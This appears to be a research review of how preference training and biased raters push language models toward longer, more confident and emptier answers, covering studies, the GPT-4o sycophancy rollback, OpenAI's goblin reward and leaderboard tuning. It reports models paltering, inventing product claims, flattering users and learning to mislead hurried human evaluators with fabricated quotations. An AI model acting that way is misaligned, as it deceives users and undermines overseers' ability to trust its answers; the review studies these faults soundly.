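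AI judges don't always match expert graders, even when the experts give a single, agreed assessment. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's public procurement tribunal. None passed the written part, in which candidates draft a judgment, and the AI judges' assessments often differed from the official committee's.

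### Copied, exaggerated or invented

Automatic raters' preference for length and tidy presentation probably comes from human readers. Chatbot Arena's voters favor longer answers, and the people who labelled the Skywork data usually chose the answer with a list. Developers train reward models on such choices and often select AI judges that agree with those choices.

Some evidence suggests that AI judges exaggerate the preferences they copied from people. In the story experiment, they leaned in the same direction as lay readers, but further. Feuer and colleagues also compared several rankings of eight leading models. Chatbot Arena's ranking, which is based on human votes, had a correlation of 0.68 with HELM and 0.65 with LiveBench, two sets of tests with known answers. Arena-Hard's ranking, which is based on an AI judge, had correlations of only 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench. This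 suggests that AI judges give less credit than people do for the abilities those tests measure. However, eight models are too few to settle the matter, and Arena-Hard uses different questions from the ones Chatbot Arena's visitors ask.

Needless jargon and vagueness are the best candidates for a preference that reward models did not learn from people, because people reject both when a better version is beside them and the older reward models did not. But the people who labelled the Skywork data slightly favoured jargon in ordinary comparisons, so reward models that fail to penalise needless jargon may have overgeneralised a real human preference.

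Replacing automatic raters with hurried lay readers would therefore remove only part of the bias. Using experts might remove more, but the clearest evidence that experts have different tastes in open-ended writing comes from two graduate students.

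## Models compared before and after preference training

Raters' taste can explain hollow answers only if training on their verdicts changes what models write. To find out, researchers compare a model's answers before and after preference training. (The earlier comparison of Llama-2 with and without RLHF doesn't settle this, because it tested how the model rated sentences, not how it wrote.)

These comparisons are easy to misread because most chat models learn to imitate sample answers before preference training begins. Developers often release only the base model and the finished one, so a difference between the two could come from either step. If the sample answers used grand language, a model could pick it up by imitating them. A study isolates the effect of preference training only if its "before" model has already been trained on sample answers.

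### Empty rhetoric in a simulated shop

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to advise shoppers. In each conversation, a customer needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and could buy one of three products or nothing. The assistant had a list of the products' features, but the customer could learn about them only by asking. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It read conversations from two shops and chose the shop with the more satisfying service. The researchers used 10,000 of these choices for preference training. They also put ten of the scenarios to people, and the majority agreed with the simulated customer on all ten.

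In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues measured how often the models' answers contained empty rhetoric, weasel words, paltering and unverified claims. In one example of empty rhetoric, a customer asks which of three televisions has an OLED screen. The assistant's list gives no screen type for the first two and says the third is LED. Before preference training, the model reported exactly that. Afterwards, it replied that the first two might offer a better picture, with "deeper blacks, more vibrant colors" and a good view from the side. The new answer sounds more informative, but the customer still doesn't know whether either television has an OLED screen.

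The researchers used three sets of test questions. Marketplace consists of shopping conversations like those used in training. BullshitEval has 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of AI assistant, such as financial advisers and estate agents. Political Neutrality asks about political opinions, human rights and conspiracy theories. All four faults became more common on all three:

| Fault | Marketplace | BullshitEval | Political Neutrality |
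|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | +39.8 | +9.4 | +6.1 |
| Weasel words | +26.8 | +9.9 | +9.8 |
| Paltering | +57.8 | +7.9 | +4.1 |
| Unverified claims | +55.6 | +9.4 | +4.2 |

The paper gives these increases as percentages without saying whether they are relative or in percentage points. If 20% of answers originally contained empty rhetoric, a relative increase of 39.8% would bring the figure to 28%, while an increase of 39.8 percentage points would bring it to about 60%. Percentage points are much more likely, because the paper's charts show shares of answers and a relative increase of only 56% in unverified claims would be hard to reconcile with the results of a related test. In that test, when the list didn't specify whether a product had the desired feature, Llama-3-8B claimed that it did in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% afterwards.

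Liang and colleagues also calculated their measure of indifference to truth, the Bullshit Index:

index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the probabilities a model assigns to statements and whether it asserts them. The index is near 0 if the assertions closely follow those probabilities and near 1 if they are unrelated. A model that systematically lied, always asserting the opposite of what it rated as likely, would also score near 0 because its assertions would still depend on those probabilities. Training raised the index by 0.285. The model's estimates of which products had the feature changed less than its tendency to report those estimates.

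A variation on the training helps identify the cause. In this version, the simulated customer learned whether its purchase had the required feature before it compared the shops. Purchases scored from −1 for a product without the feature up to 1 for the cheapest suitable one, and buying nothing scored 0. Customers of Llama-2-7B averaged −0.71 after the ordinary training and +0.18 after the variation. Since the model and the training method were the same, the difference came from what the customer knew when it rated the shops. The researchers did not report whether the variation also reduced empty rhetoric.

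The "before" models were probably not base models, since they already answer in a polite customer-service tone in the published examples. The increases therefore seem to come from an additional round of preference training, not from imitating sample answers.

The size of the increase in empty rhetoric is less certain, because the AI judge that labelled the answers, OpenAI's o3-mini, agreed with the majority of people on empty rhetoric only 70% of the time. Random mistakes by the judge would make the increase look smaller than it was. But if the judge mistook enthusiasm for emptiness, the increase would look larger, because the trained models' answers also sound more enthusiastic in the published examples.

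The largest increase also comes from a sales setting, where customers like good news and can't check it. Many of the BullshitEval scenarios involve recommending a product or service. The political questions are the closest to preference-only questions, and empty rhetoric increased by only 6.1 points on them. Because the preference training covered only shopping, that figure measures how far the effect spread to another subject. Training on raters' verdicts about political answers could have a larger or smaller effect.

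Liang and colleagues also estimated how each fault affected customers' outcomes in the shop when the other three stayed the same. Paltering and unverified claims led to worse purchases, but empty rhetoric had no significant effect before or after training.

### Answers that grew longer

The best-known evidence on length comes from an older paper, *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023). The researchers started with models already trained on sample answers, so their experiment isolates preference training. They used three sets of comparisons: answers to general questions judged by people (WebGPT), answers to technical questions ranked by readers' upvotes (Stack), and conversations labeled automatically (RLCD).

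To measure how much of the gain in reward came from length, researchers sorted answers by length into groups 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each group. Any gain within a group had to come mostly from something other than length, and the researchers attributed the rest of the overall gain to longer answers.

| Comparisons | Average length before and after | Share of reward gain due to length |
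|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 tokens | 98% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 tokens | 47% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 tokens | 73% |

The WebGPT figure is less reliable because few answers after training were as short as the original ones, which left little to compare within each length group. But when the researchers tripled the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the average WebGPT answer grew to only 120 tokens. The gain was smaller, and length still accounted for about 85% of it. The Stack answers were already close to the maximum length, so they had less room to grow.

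Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that considered only length. An answer earned the most for hitting a target length, and less the further it was from the target. They had AI judges compare the resulting models with the starting models:

| Comparisons | Wins after training with the reward model | Wins after training on length alone | Wins for the longest of eight original answers |
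|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

Rewarding length alone worked about as well as using a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons. The last column is evidence that this wasn't just because the AI judges liked longer answers. For WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight original answers was longer on average than the answers from the model trained on length, but it won less often. Training on length must therefore have changed something else the judges liked. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty discouraged the model from padding its answers with repetition, so it wrote more descriptively. If so, rewarding one simple feature can change a model's style in unintended ways.

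The lengthening probably depended on the reward models of the time. Their scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72 in these experiments, far more strongly than those of the newer Skywork reward models that Fein and colleagues tested. The two studies calculated the correlations differently, but the gap is large, and training with a newer reward model would be unlikely to double the length of an answer just because longer answers score higher.

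### More convincing but no more correct

Longer or more polished answers might also be better. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using questions with known answers. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a computer program. Both models had already learned from human-written examples, so this study also isolates the effect of preference training.

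The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and the other with a reward model based on people's verdicts on similar arguments. They rewarded the programming model if its program passed the two easiest tests, since people checking programs under time pressure tend to try simple cases. People then judged 250 answers from each model, with three minutes for each argument and ten for each program.

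| Source of the reward | Rise in answers people approved | Wrong answers people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Two easy program tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed. People made more mistakes even though they used the full three minutes on the arguments and spent slightly longer than before on the programs, so the mistakes were not due to reduced effort. As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward. Accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often, so the problem lay in the reward rather than the training method.

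However, the time limit matters because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read carefully in three minutes. People misjudged more than 40% of the model's answers even before preference training, compared with about 50% if they had guessed.

The persuasive answers could also be specific. On a question about open-access journals, the original model argued in general terms that publishers would have more money to invest. The trained model supported the same wrong choice with quotations full of dollar amounts, which Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated. This fits the earlier finding that one reward model gave higher scores to invented details. The trained model's arguments were also less often self-contradictory.

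Preference training can evidently make a model more specific when specific evidence persuades the rater. A question about a promise to the dead gives a model fewer facts to invent, so under the same pressure it might rely more on tone. Wen and colleagues did not test such questions.

### Nouns, "nuanced" and "underscore"

The evidence on abstract vocabulary covers much more text but makes it harder to separate the effects of preference training from those of imitation. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) collected 12,000 human texts, including news, fiction, academic papers and television scripts. They gave each model about 500 words of a text, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the result with what the human author wrote next. The models included two sizes of Llama 3, in both base and finished "Instruct" versions, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and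 GPT-4o Mini.

The finished models used nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives) at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate. A sentence from Llama 3 70B Instruct about "deforestation, habitat destruction, and pollution" and "sustainable consumption patterns" contains four. The finished models also used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", at two to five times the human rate. The Llama base models used both features at rates much closer to those of human writers.

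The same pattern appears in individual words. Llama 3 70B Instruct used "palpable" 47 times as often as people did and "intricate" 27 times as often. GPT-4o used "tapestry" 155 times as often, and the word appeared in 23% of its texts. The Llama base models also overused some words, but mostly odd ones such as "bananas" and "Deborah", which one text repeated 308 times.

Reinhart and colleagues suspect that the words GPT-4o overuses reflect a tendency to write grandiose and possibly hollow summary sentences. Their counts can't confirm this because they measure style, not substance. Linguists in fact call noun-heavy prose "informationally dense" because it packs more into each clause. The researchers also say they can't determine which part of the further training caused the change, because the companies have not published enough detail.

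In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) looked for a link between word overuse and raters' preferences. They first had the base and Instruct versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue 9,853 medical abstracts. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words, and "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. The exact increase for "nuanced" is unreliable because the base model used the word only about once in 2.3 million words. The roughly 29-fold increase for "underscore" is more reliable.

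They then tested whether people prefer such words. The Instruct model wrote many versions of the same abstracts, and the researchers paired versions of similar length, one with many of the overused words and one with few. They left out notorious examples such as "realm". They recruited 400 participants, mostly in Africa, because technology companies often hire labellers in poorer countries. They removed almost half of the participants for carelessness, which left 4,039 verdicts. Participants chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

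The preference is statistically significant but very small. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it corresponds to a score gap of about 0.1. If a single use of "underscore" accounted for the whole gap, the earlier formula implies that training with a drift penalty of β = 0.1 would increase the likelihood of an abstract with the word, relative to one without it, about 2.6-fold. A 29-fold increase would require a β of about 0.03. In the experiment, many words contributed to the gap, so each probably had an even smaller effect.

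This small preference could explain the increase if Meta's training pushed very hard toward high scores, or if its labellers liked these words more than the participants did. Otherwise, much of the increase must have come from elsewhere, and the sample answers are a plausible source. Juzek and Ward set this possibility aside because nobody had shown that imitation causes word overuse, but it hadn't been ruled out.

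Later work extends the pattern to more models. In *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias*, Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026) compared human writing with base and Instruct models from six families. According to Reinhart's annotated bibliography, *llm style*, they found a shift towards words of Romance origin, which tend to sound more formal in English (such as "commence" instead of "begin"). They present their measure as a way to isolate preference training, but the difference between base and Instruct models normally also reflects training on sample answers, a weakness the earlier studies share.

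Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model with a penalty for length. The model began to favour some denser grammatical constructions, which suggests that some of the density could be a side effect of keeping answers short. A developer who penalises length might get shorter answers that are harder to read.

### Matching phrases and false contrasts

Hardly anyone has measured balanced-seeming structure before and after preference training. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines the related habit of rejecting one description to replace it with a grander one. The profound-sounding answer about promises does this when it says the question is "not whether we keep the promise but how the promise keeps us". The paper identifies RLHF as probably the decisive cause, but acknowledges that its measurements can't establish this. They compare finished models with human writers and include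 no base models. The paper also points to marketing copy and motivational posts in the pretraining data, where the habit is common.

Reinhart and colleagues found that finished models made heavy use of phrasal coordination, in which "and" joins two similar words or phrases, as in "fidelity and freedom" or "reverence and authenticity". GPT-4o used it at 1.9 times the human rate. This is weak evidence of a profound-sounding style. Such pairs can give a sentence a balanced rhythm, but they are also common in ordinary lists, and they don't set one consideration against another.

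### How much each feature increases

| Feature | Measured change | Due to preference training? |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 27% to 130% longer | Yes, with reward models from 2023 |
| Abstract or technical vocabulary | Nominalisations at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate, from near the human rate in base models | Partly, at most; sample answers may also contribute |
| Confident tone | Claims about unspecified product features up from 21% to 85% of cases | Yes, in a simulated shop |
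| Balanced-seeming structure | No direct measurement | Unknown |

Preference training therefore increases length and confident assertion, at least under some conditions. The effect on confidence depends heavily on the subject. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, weasel words on political questions rose by 9.8 points and unverified claims by only 4.2. Training led the model to make firm promises to shoppers but made it vaguer about politics, where a firm answer could displease half of its readers.

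## Records from deployed chatbots

The companies that make the leading chatbots rarely disclose which rewards they train on, but occasionally one explains why a product's writing changed. These accounts describe full-scale training and real users, which could only be approximated in the experiments above, though the companies decide what to publish.

### How goblins got into ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives the clearest public account of how a reward led to a verbal habit. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming at the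 time.

The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4. A second investigation found it concentrated among users who had chosen an optional personality called Nerdy, whose instructions told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", which works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response as in other settings.

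The instructions alone could explain some of this, since a model told to be playful will produce odd metaphors. To see whether training had contributed, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored answers containing either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

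That percentage counts datasets, so it doesn't show how large the advantage was. The answers also weren't controlled rewrite pairs. Answers that mentioned a goblin were probably more playful in other ways, and the playfulness may have raised their reward. The distinction hardly matters for the effect on training, because a word that often accompanies whatever raises the reward becomes more common too, as the covariance result from Shapira and colleagues implies.

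OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. During training, however, mentions also rose in samples without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions rose from 1 answer in 100 to 10 in 100 with the instructions, they might have risen from 1 in 10,000 to 10 in 10,000 without them. Reused text could then carry the habit further:

1. The reward favours playful answers, and some of those mention goblins.
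2. Training makes such answers more likely, so the model mentions goblins more often.
3. Developers use some of the model's answers as sample answers for later training.
4. A model that imitates the samples mentions goblins even where no reward favours them.

OpenAI found many sample answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the training data for GPT-5.5. It also found a suspicious number of mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet its use of "goblin" and "gremlin" rose again from GPT-5.4.

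This loop complicates the earlier comparisons of models before and after preference training. If a new model learns a habit by imitating sample answers from an older model, the habit may still have started with a reward, so attributing the whole increase to imitation could miss the original cause.

Figures in *Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* (2026), a blog post about the case, fit this account less well. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, use of "goblin" rose about fortyfold under the Nerdy personality but fell by 3.2% under the default one. The spread that OpenAI saw in training samples had therefore not reached most ordinary conversations by GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5's behaviour is stronger evidence of that spread.

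OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company also added an instruction to Codex. The instruction forbids any mention of goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

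Mentions in GPT-5.4 fell after March, but OpenAI attributes that drop to the withdrawal of the personality. It gives no figures for a model trained without the reward, and it changed the reward and the data at the same time. The case is good evidence that training on a rater's verdicts can make a habit more common, but much weaker evidence that correcting the rater removes the habit.

Outside researchers can at least recreate the imitation step. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) gave a small Qwen model 10,000 ordinary requests, along with the opening line of the Nerdy instructions and an order to always include a goblin, and kept only the answers that mentioned one. When asked the time in Perth, the model cited an ancient goblin saying that "the time is never quite what it seems". Training on such answers involves no reward, so it can help show how far a habit spreads through imitation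 alone.

Use of the word "goblin" is much easier to study than prose that only sounds profound, because a program can count the word and a playful metaphor need not replace any content. The Nerdy reward also applied to only one rarely used setting. If a general reward model preferred assertive or abstract prose, that preference would affect every answer without having to spread from one setting to others. But the goblin case provides no evidence that OpenAI's general rewards had such a preference.

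### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its chat models on several rewards at once, each with its own weight, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and incorporated newer data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

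OpenAI did not publish the weights, but invented numbers can illustrate how this can happen. Suppose that an extra standard deviation of flattery lowers an answer's primary reward by 0.3 points and raises its thumbs reward by 0.5. If the primary reward has 80% of the total weight, the flattery lowers the combined reward by 0.14 points. If that share falls to 50%, the flattery raises the combined reward by 0.10 points, so training now encourages it even though the effect of flattery on each reward is unchanged. A developer could make a model's prose emptier in the same way, by adding a reward that dilutes an existing penalty for vagueness.

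OpenAI's automatic evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

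A test of what users prefer can't reveal a fault that users like, just as a gold reward model can't reveal a bias it shares. OpenAI acknowledged afterwards that its evaluations may miss subtle changes in tone or style. People who spend a lot of time with a model may notice these changes, and OpenAI said it would give their judgement more weight.

OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, calls the updated model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous" and blames too much attention to short-term feedback. Warm reassurance could easily replace specific advice, but neither statement includes measurements of length, vagueness or content, so it is unknown whether the update made answers less substantive. The evidence about the cause is also weaker than in the goblin case. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and restoring the previous model undid every change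 at once, so the rollback could not show which change was responsible.

### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Public rankings give companies another reason to tailor their chatbots' answers to voters' taste. When Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena. Its announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, said the score came from an "experimental chat version". Meta released a different version to the public.

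The experimental version of Meta's Maverick model ranked second on LMArena. When LMArena added the released version, it ranked 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Meta said it had tuned the experimental version for "conversationality". LMArena described that version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and LMArena changed its own rules.

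Readers readily noticed the experimental version's style. In an anecdotal account quoted on the blog thezvi, one reader complained that replies opened with "That's a very insightful question!" and ran to over 1,000 words on simple matters, with emojis, pointless numbered lists and unnecessary bold text.

The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that the experimental version fell from second place to fifth when LMArena corrected for length and formatting. That drop is small compared with the distance to 32nd place, so length and formatting seem to explain only part of the gap between the two versions. The rest could come from praise, an enthusiastic tone or better answers, which can't be told apart from the rankings.

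*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had also privately tested 27 model variants on LMArena before the launch, and that LMArena allowed some companies to publish only their best results. Publishing only the top-scoring variant works like best-of-N sampling applied to whole models, and would favour whatever style voters like even if the company never trained on votes.

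It would also favour variants that scored well by chance. If the scores of 27 equally good variants had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring one would appear about 20 points better than it really was.

When Singh and colleagues raised the share of data from the ranking in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on the AI-judged Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They regard gains like this as overfitting to the ranking. Some of the improvement may be real, since the data includes the sort of questions people ask chatbots. They acknowledge that many of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking.

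### Explanations for dense and wordy prose

In September 2026, an Anthropic engineer came closest to blaming rewards for hard-to-read prose. IT之家's *Anthropic 工程师解释为何 Claude 写作变差*, a Chinese news report, summarises the engineer's explanation of why Claude's writing declined after Opus 4.6. According to the report, later models had trained more on mathematics and code and practised writing technical explanations for other models. In training, some rewards favoured text that people could understand and others text that a model could. Because a model can process far more information at once than a person, the rewards for text that a model could understand encouraged writing that was too dense for people.

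This resembles Heilig's claim that GPT-5's fiction appeals to other models more than to people, but the engineer was describing what models can understand, not what they like. Dense writing packs too much content into each sentence and hollow writing has too little, but a hurried reader may struggle to tell them apart because both can be full of abstract terms and hard to paraphrase. If the engineer is right, some prose that people dismiss as empty may be dense, and its style may come partly from training on checkable questions.

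Anthropic has also reported that Claude Opus 5's answers in multi-turn safety tests tended to be longer and more detailed than desirable. In a separate report, Anthropic described the reasoning text of Claude Mythos 5 as denser and more full of jargon than that of earlier models. Anthropic does not link either fault to a reward in these passages.

The engineer said that Anthropic had found a better balance in Opus 5.5. Playtech's *Claude Opus 5.5 renunță aproape complet la unul dintre cele mai evidente*, a Romanian news report, gives measurements by Arena, as LMArena is now called:

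| Measure | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Em dashes per 1,000 words | 15.2 | 0.8 |
| Semicolons per 1,000 words | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| Words per sentence | 12.1 | 10.0 |
| Words per answer | 453 | 481 |

The sentences became shorter while the answers became longer, so one part of a model's style can improve as another gets worse. None of these counts measures how much information an answer contains.

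OpenAI's statements about its models' prose reveal less about the cause. In January 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had "screwed up" the writing of GPT-5.2. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026) attributes the decline to a deliberate choice to put technical gains first. That would mean OpenAI neglected writing, not that it rewarded bad writing.

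OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (August 2026) announced more direct answers with less formatting, but did not describe any change to the rewards. In its example, a cyclist asks whether they can ride to the beach without getting soaked. An older model answers in nearly 180 words, including a bulleted list, and the new one in about 70. The new answer is easier to use, but it leaves out a warning about dangerous surf and rip currents.

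### Few cases and no control groups

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, reviewed reports about such habits from eight developers and their users. They note that companies' release pages describe goals and selected examples, and that comparable measurements of the newest models are scarce.

A handful of disclosures can't show how often style rewards change a product's writing, because companies choose what to explain. The disclosures could understate the frequency, since a reward that gradually made prose more abstract might never prompt an investigation, whereas goblins were conspicuous, countable and funny. They could also overstate it, since companies have little reason to report a biased reward that had no effect.

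None of the cases had a control group. GPT-5.5 differs from GPT-5.4 in much more than its exposure to goblins, and the two versions of Maverick may have differed in more than style. To isolate the effect of a reward, a company would need to train the same starting model twice, with and without that reward, changing nothing else. Readers who didn't know which model wrote each answer could then compare how much substance the answers contained. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have the models and the reward records for such a test, but their accounts of these cases don't include one.

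## Attempts to remove the bias or replace the rater

If biased raters cause models to write answers that sound profound but say little, training with a better rater should produce fewer of them. Testing this requires measuring both the rater and the prose of a model trained on its scores. The earlier evidence on retraining with counterexamples, removing internal directions and adding a style detector covers only the rater. In research on length bias, several groups have also trained language models on the corrected scores.

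### Separating length from quality

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, built a reward model that gives each answer two scores, one for length and one for quality. During training, the sum of the two has to predict which answer labellers chose. The researchers also add a penalty:

penalty = |correlation of quality score with length| − correlation of length score with length

The penalty is lowest when the length score closely follows the number of tokens and the quality score does not vary with it. Any preference the labellers have for longer answers should therefore end up in the length score, which the researchers discard before they train a language model.

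The correction brought the correlation between score and length close to zero, and accuracy at predicting people's choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But the model still preferred longer answers. When people had chosen the shorter answer, the corrected model agreed with them 45% of the time, up from 39%. Together with its results on the other pairs, this means it picked the longer answer about 73% of the time, compared with 78% before the correction and 66% for people. The correlation across answers to many questions can evidently be zero while the rater still favours the longer of two answers to the same question.

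Chen and colleagues then trained a small model, Vicuna-7B, on the quality score. Eight college students compared its answers with those of models trained on an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. The answers had similar average lengths, and the students preferred those from the model trained on the quality score. This is encouraging, but the students judged general quality, and nobody counted the specific claims in the answers.

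*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) corrects a reward model's scores without changing the model. It treats each score as true quality plus a bonus that depends only on length, and estimates the bonus from the average score of answers of similar length. For example, if answers of 1,000 characters average 4 points and answers of 2,000 characters average 5, the correction lowers the score of a 2,000-character answer by one point relative to that of a 1,000-character answer. The correction raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 3.1 percentage points across 33 reward models.

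They also used the corrected scores to train two language models. These are the results with one of their two reward models:

| Model | Scores used in training | Average length (characters) | Length-adjusted win rate | Average on eight ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | No extra training | 1,967 | 23.9% | 62.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 2,404 | 41.8% | 60.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Corrected | 1,867 | 51.4% | 61.9 |
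| Gemma 2 9B | No extra training | 1,521 | 47.0% | 63.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Original | 2,365 | 62.8% | 58.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Corrected | 1,798 | 69.5% | 60.8 |

Only the scores changed between the second and third rows for each model, which is good evidence that a rater's bias made the answers longer. The correction also recovered part of the ability lost in training. A simple penalty of one point per thousand characters worked almost as well for Llama. However, the win rates come from an AI judge, and the adjustment covers only length.

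Other methods estimate the length bias or teach the reward model to distinguish length from quality. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) adds a small model that learns how the reward bonus changes with length, without assuming the relationship is linear. Kim, Oh and Lee's *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* generates artificial pairs of answers meant to separate the quality of the content from wordiness.

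### When a long answer is the right one

Huang and colleagues assume that quality doesn't depend on length. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue that how length affects quality depends on the question, since a request for a beginner's explanation needs more words than a question about what makes garlic spicy. They trained reward models on the WebGPT comparisons and divided the test pairs by the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers.

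| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Errors where people wanted a long answer | Errors on the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| ODIN method | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Adjusted to the question | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

The last model, which is their own, also scores length and quality separately, but a third component uses the question to predict how much of the length score to add back.

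The same pattern appeared in the answers of models trained on these scores. GPT-4o compared those answers with the answers of a model trained on the uncorrected scores. On questions where people wanted a long answer, the model trained with the ODIN method won 26% of comparisons and lost 40%. On the other questions, it won 30% and lost 22%. The model trained with the adjusted scores won more often than it lost on both kinds of question, and its answers averaged 228 tokens instead of 261.

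Part of the lost accuracy may not be a real loss. Bu and colleagues measure accuracy against people's choices, so if length swayed some of those people, a fairer rater would disagree with them and appear less accurate. But a uniform penalty for length can still discourage useful content, even on preference-only questions. An answer about a promise to the dead, for example, needs room for an exception and a reason, and the penalty treats those the same as padding.

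### How suppressing one feature can encourage another

A correction can also change traits it was never meant to affect. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, and the earlier formula for correlated traits shows how it happens. Suppose that a reward model gives one point for each standard deviation of length, confidence and substance, and that confidence and substance are uncorrelated. Training then raises average confidence by

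(1 + correlation between confidence and length) / β

If long answers tend to hedge more, the correlation between length and confidence might be −0.5. With β = 0.5, confidence then rises by 1.0 standard deviation. When a developer removes length from the score, the second term disappears and confidence rises by 2.0 standard deviations, even though the reward for confidence hasn't changed. The reward for length had been limiting the rise, because hedges made answers longer.

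By the same calculation, removing the reward for length lowers average substance if longer answers usually contain more of it, and raises average substance if they usually contain less.

For their proof that tests on a fixed set of answers can't certify a correction, Lamparth and colleagues imagine four starting models with different correlations between the traits. The table gives the effect of the same correction on each, with β = 0.5. (It reverses the sign of the correlation with confidence used in the proof, to match the example of hedging, which doesn't affect the argument.)

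| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with substance | Change in confidence | Change in substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +1.0 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −1.0 |

The correction succeeds in the first case, improves substance but adds to another bias in the second, makes both worse in the third, and removes substance along with length in the fourth. Yet the reward model, the correction and the test answers are identical in all four cases, so any test that uses only those answers must give the same result each time, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer.

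In their experiment with a small Llama model, described earlier for its shorter and less accurate answers, higher stated confidence took the place of length. They deducted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens and trained four models at each setting. With the largest penalty, the models' average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 but became less informative, as the chance that a correct answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Without a penalty, training left confidence and accuracy where they had started, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions and the tendency to give in to users hardly changed.

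Accuracy may also have fallen because shorter answers leave less room to work something out. The experiment covers only one small model with one reward model. Still, it is worrying that a method intended to reduce padding made answers more assured and less reliable.

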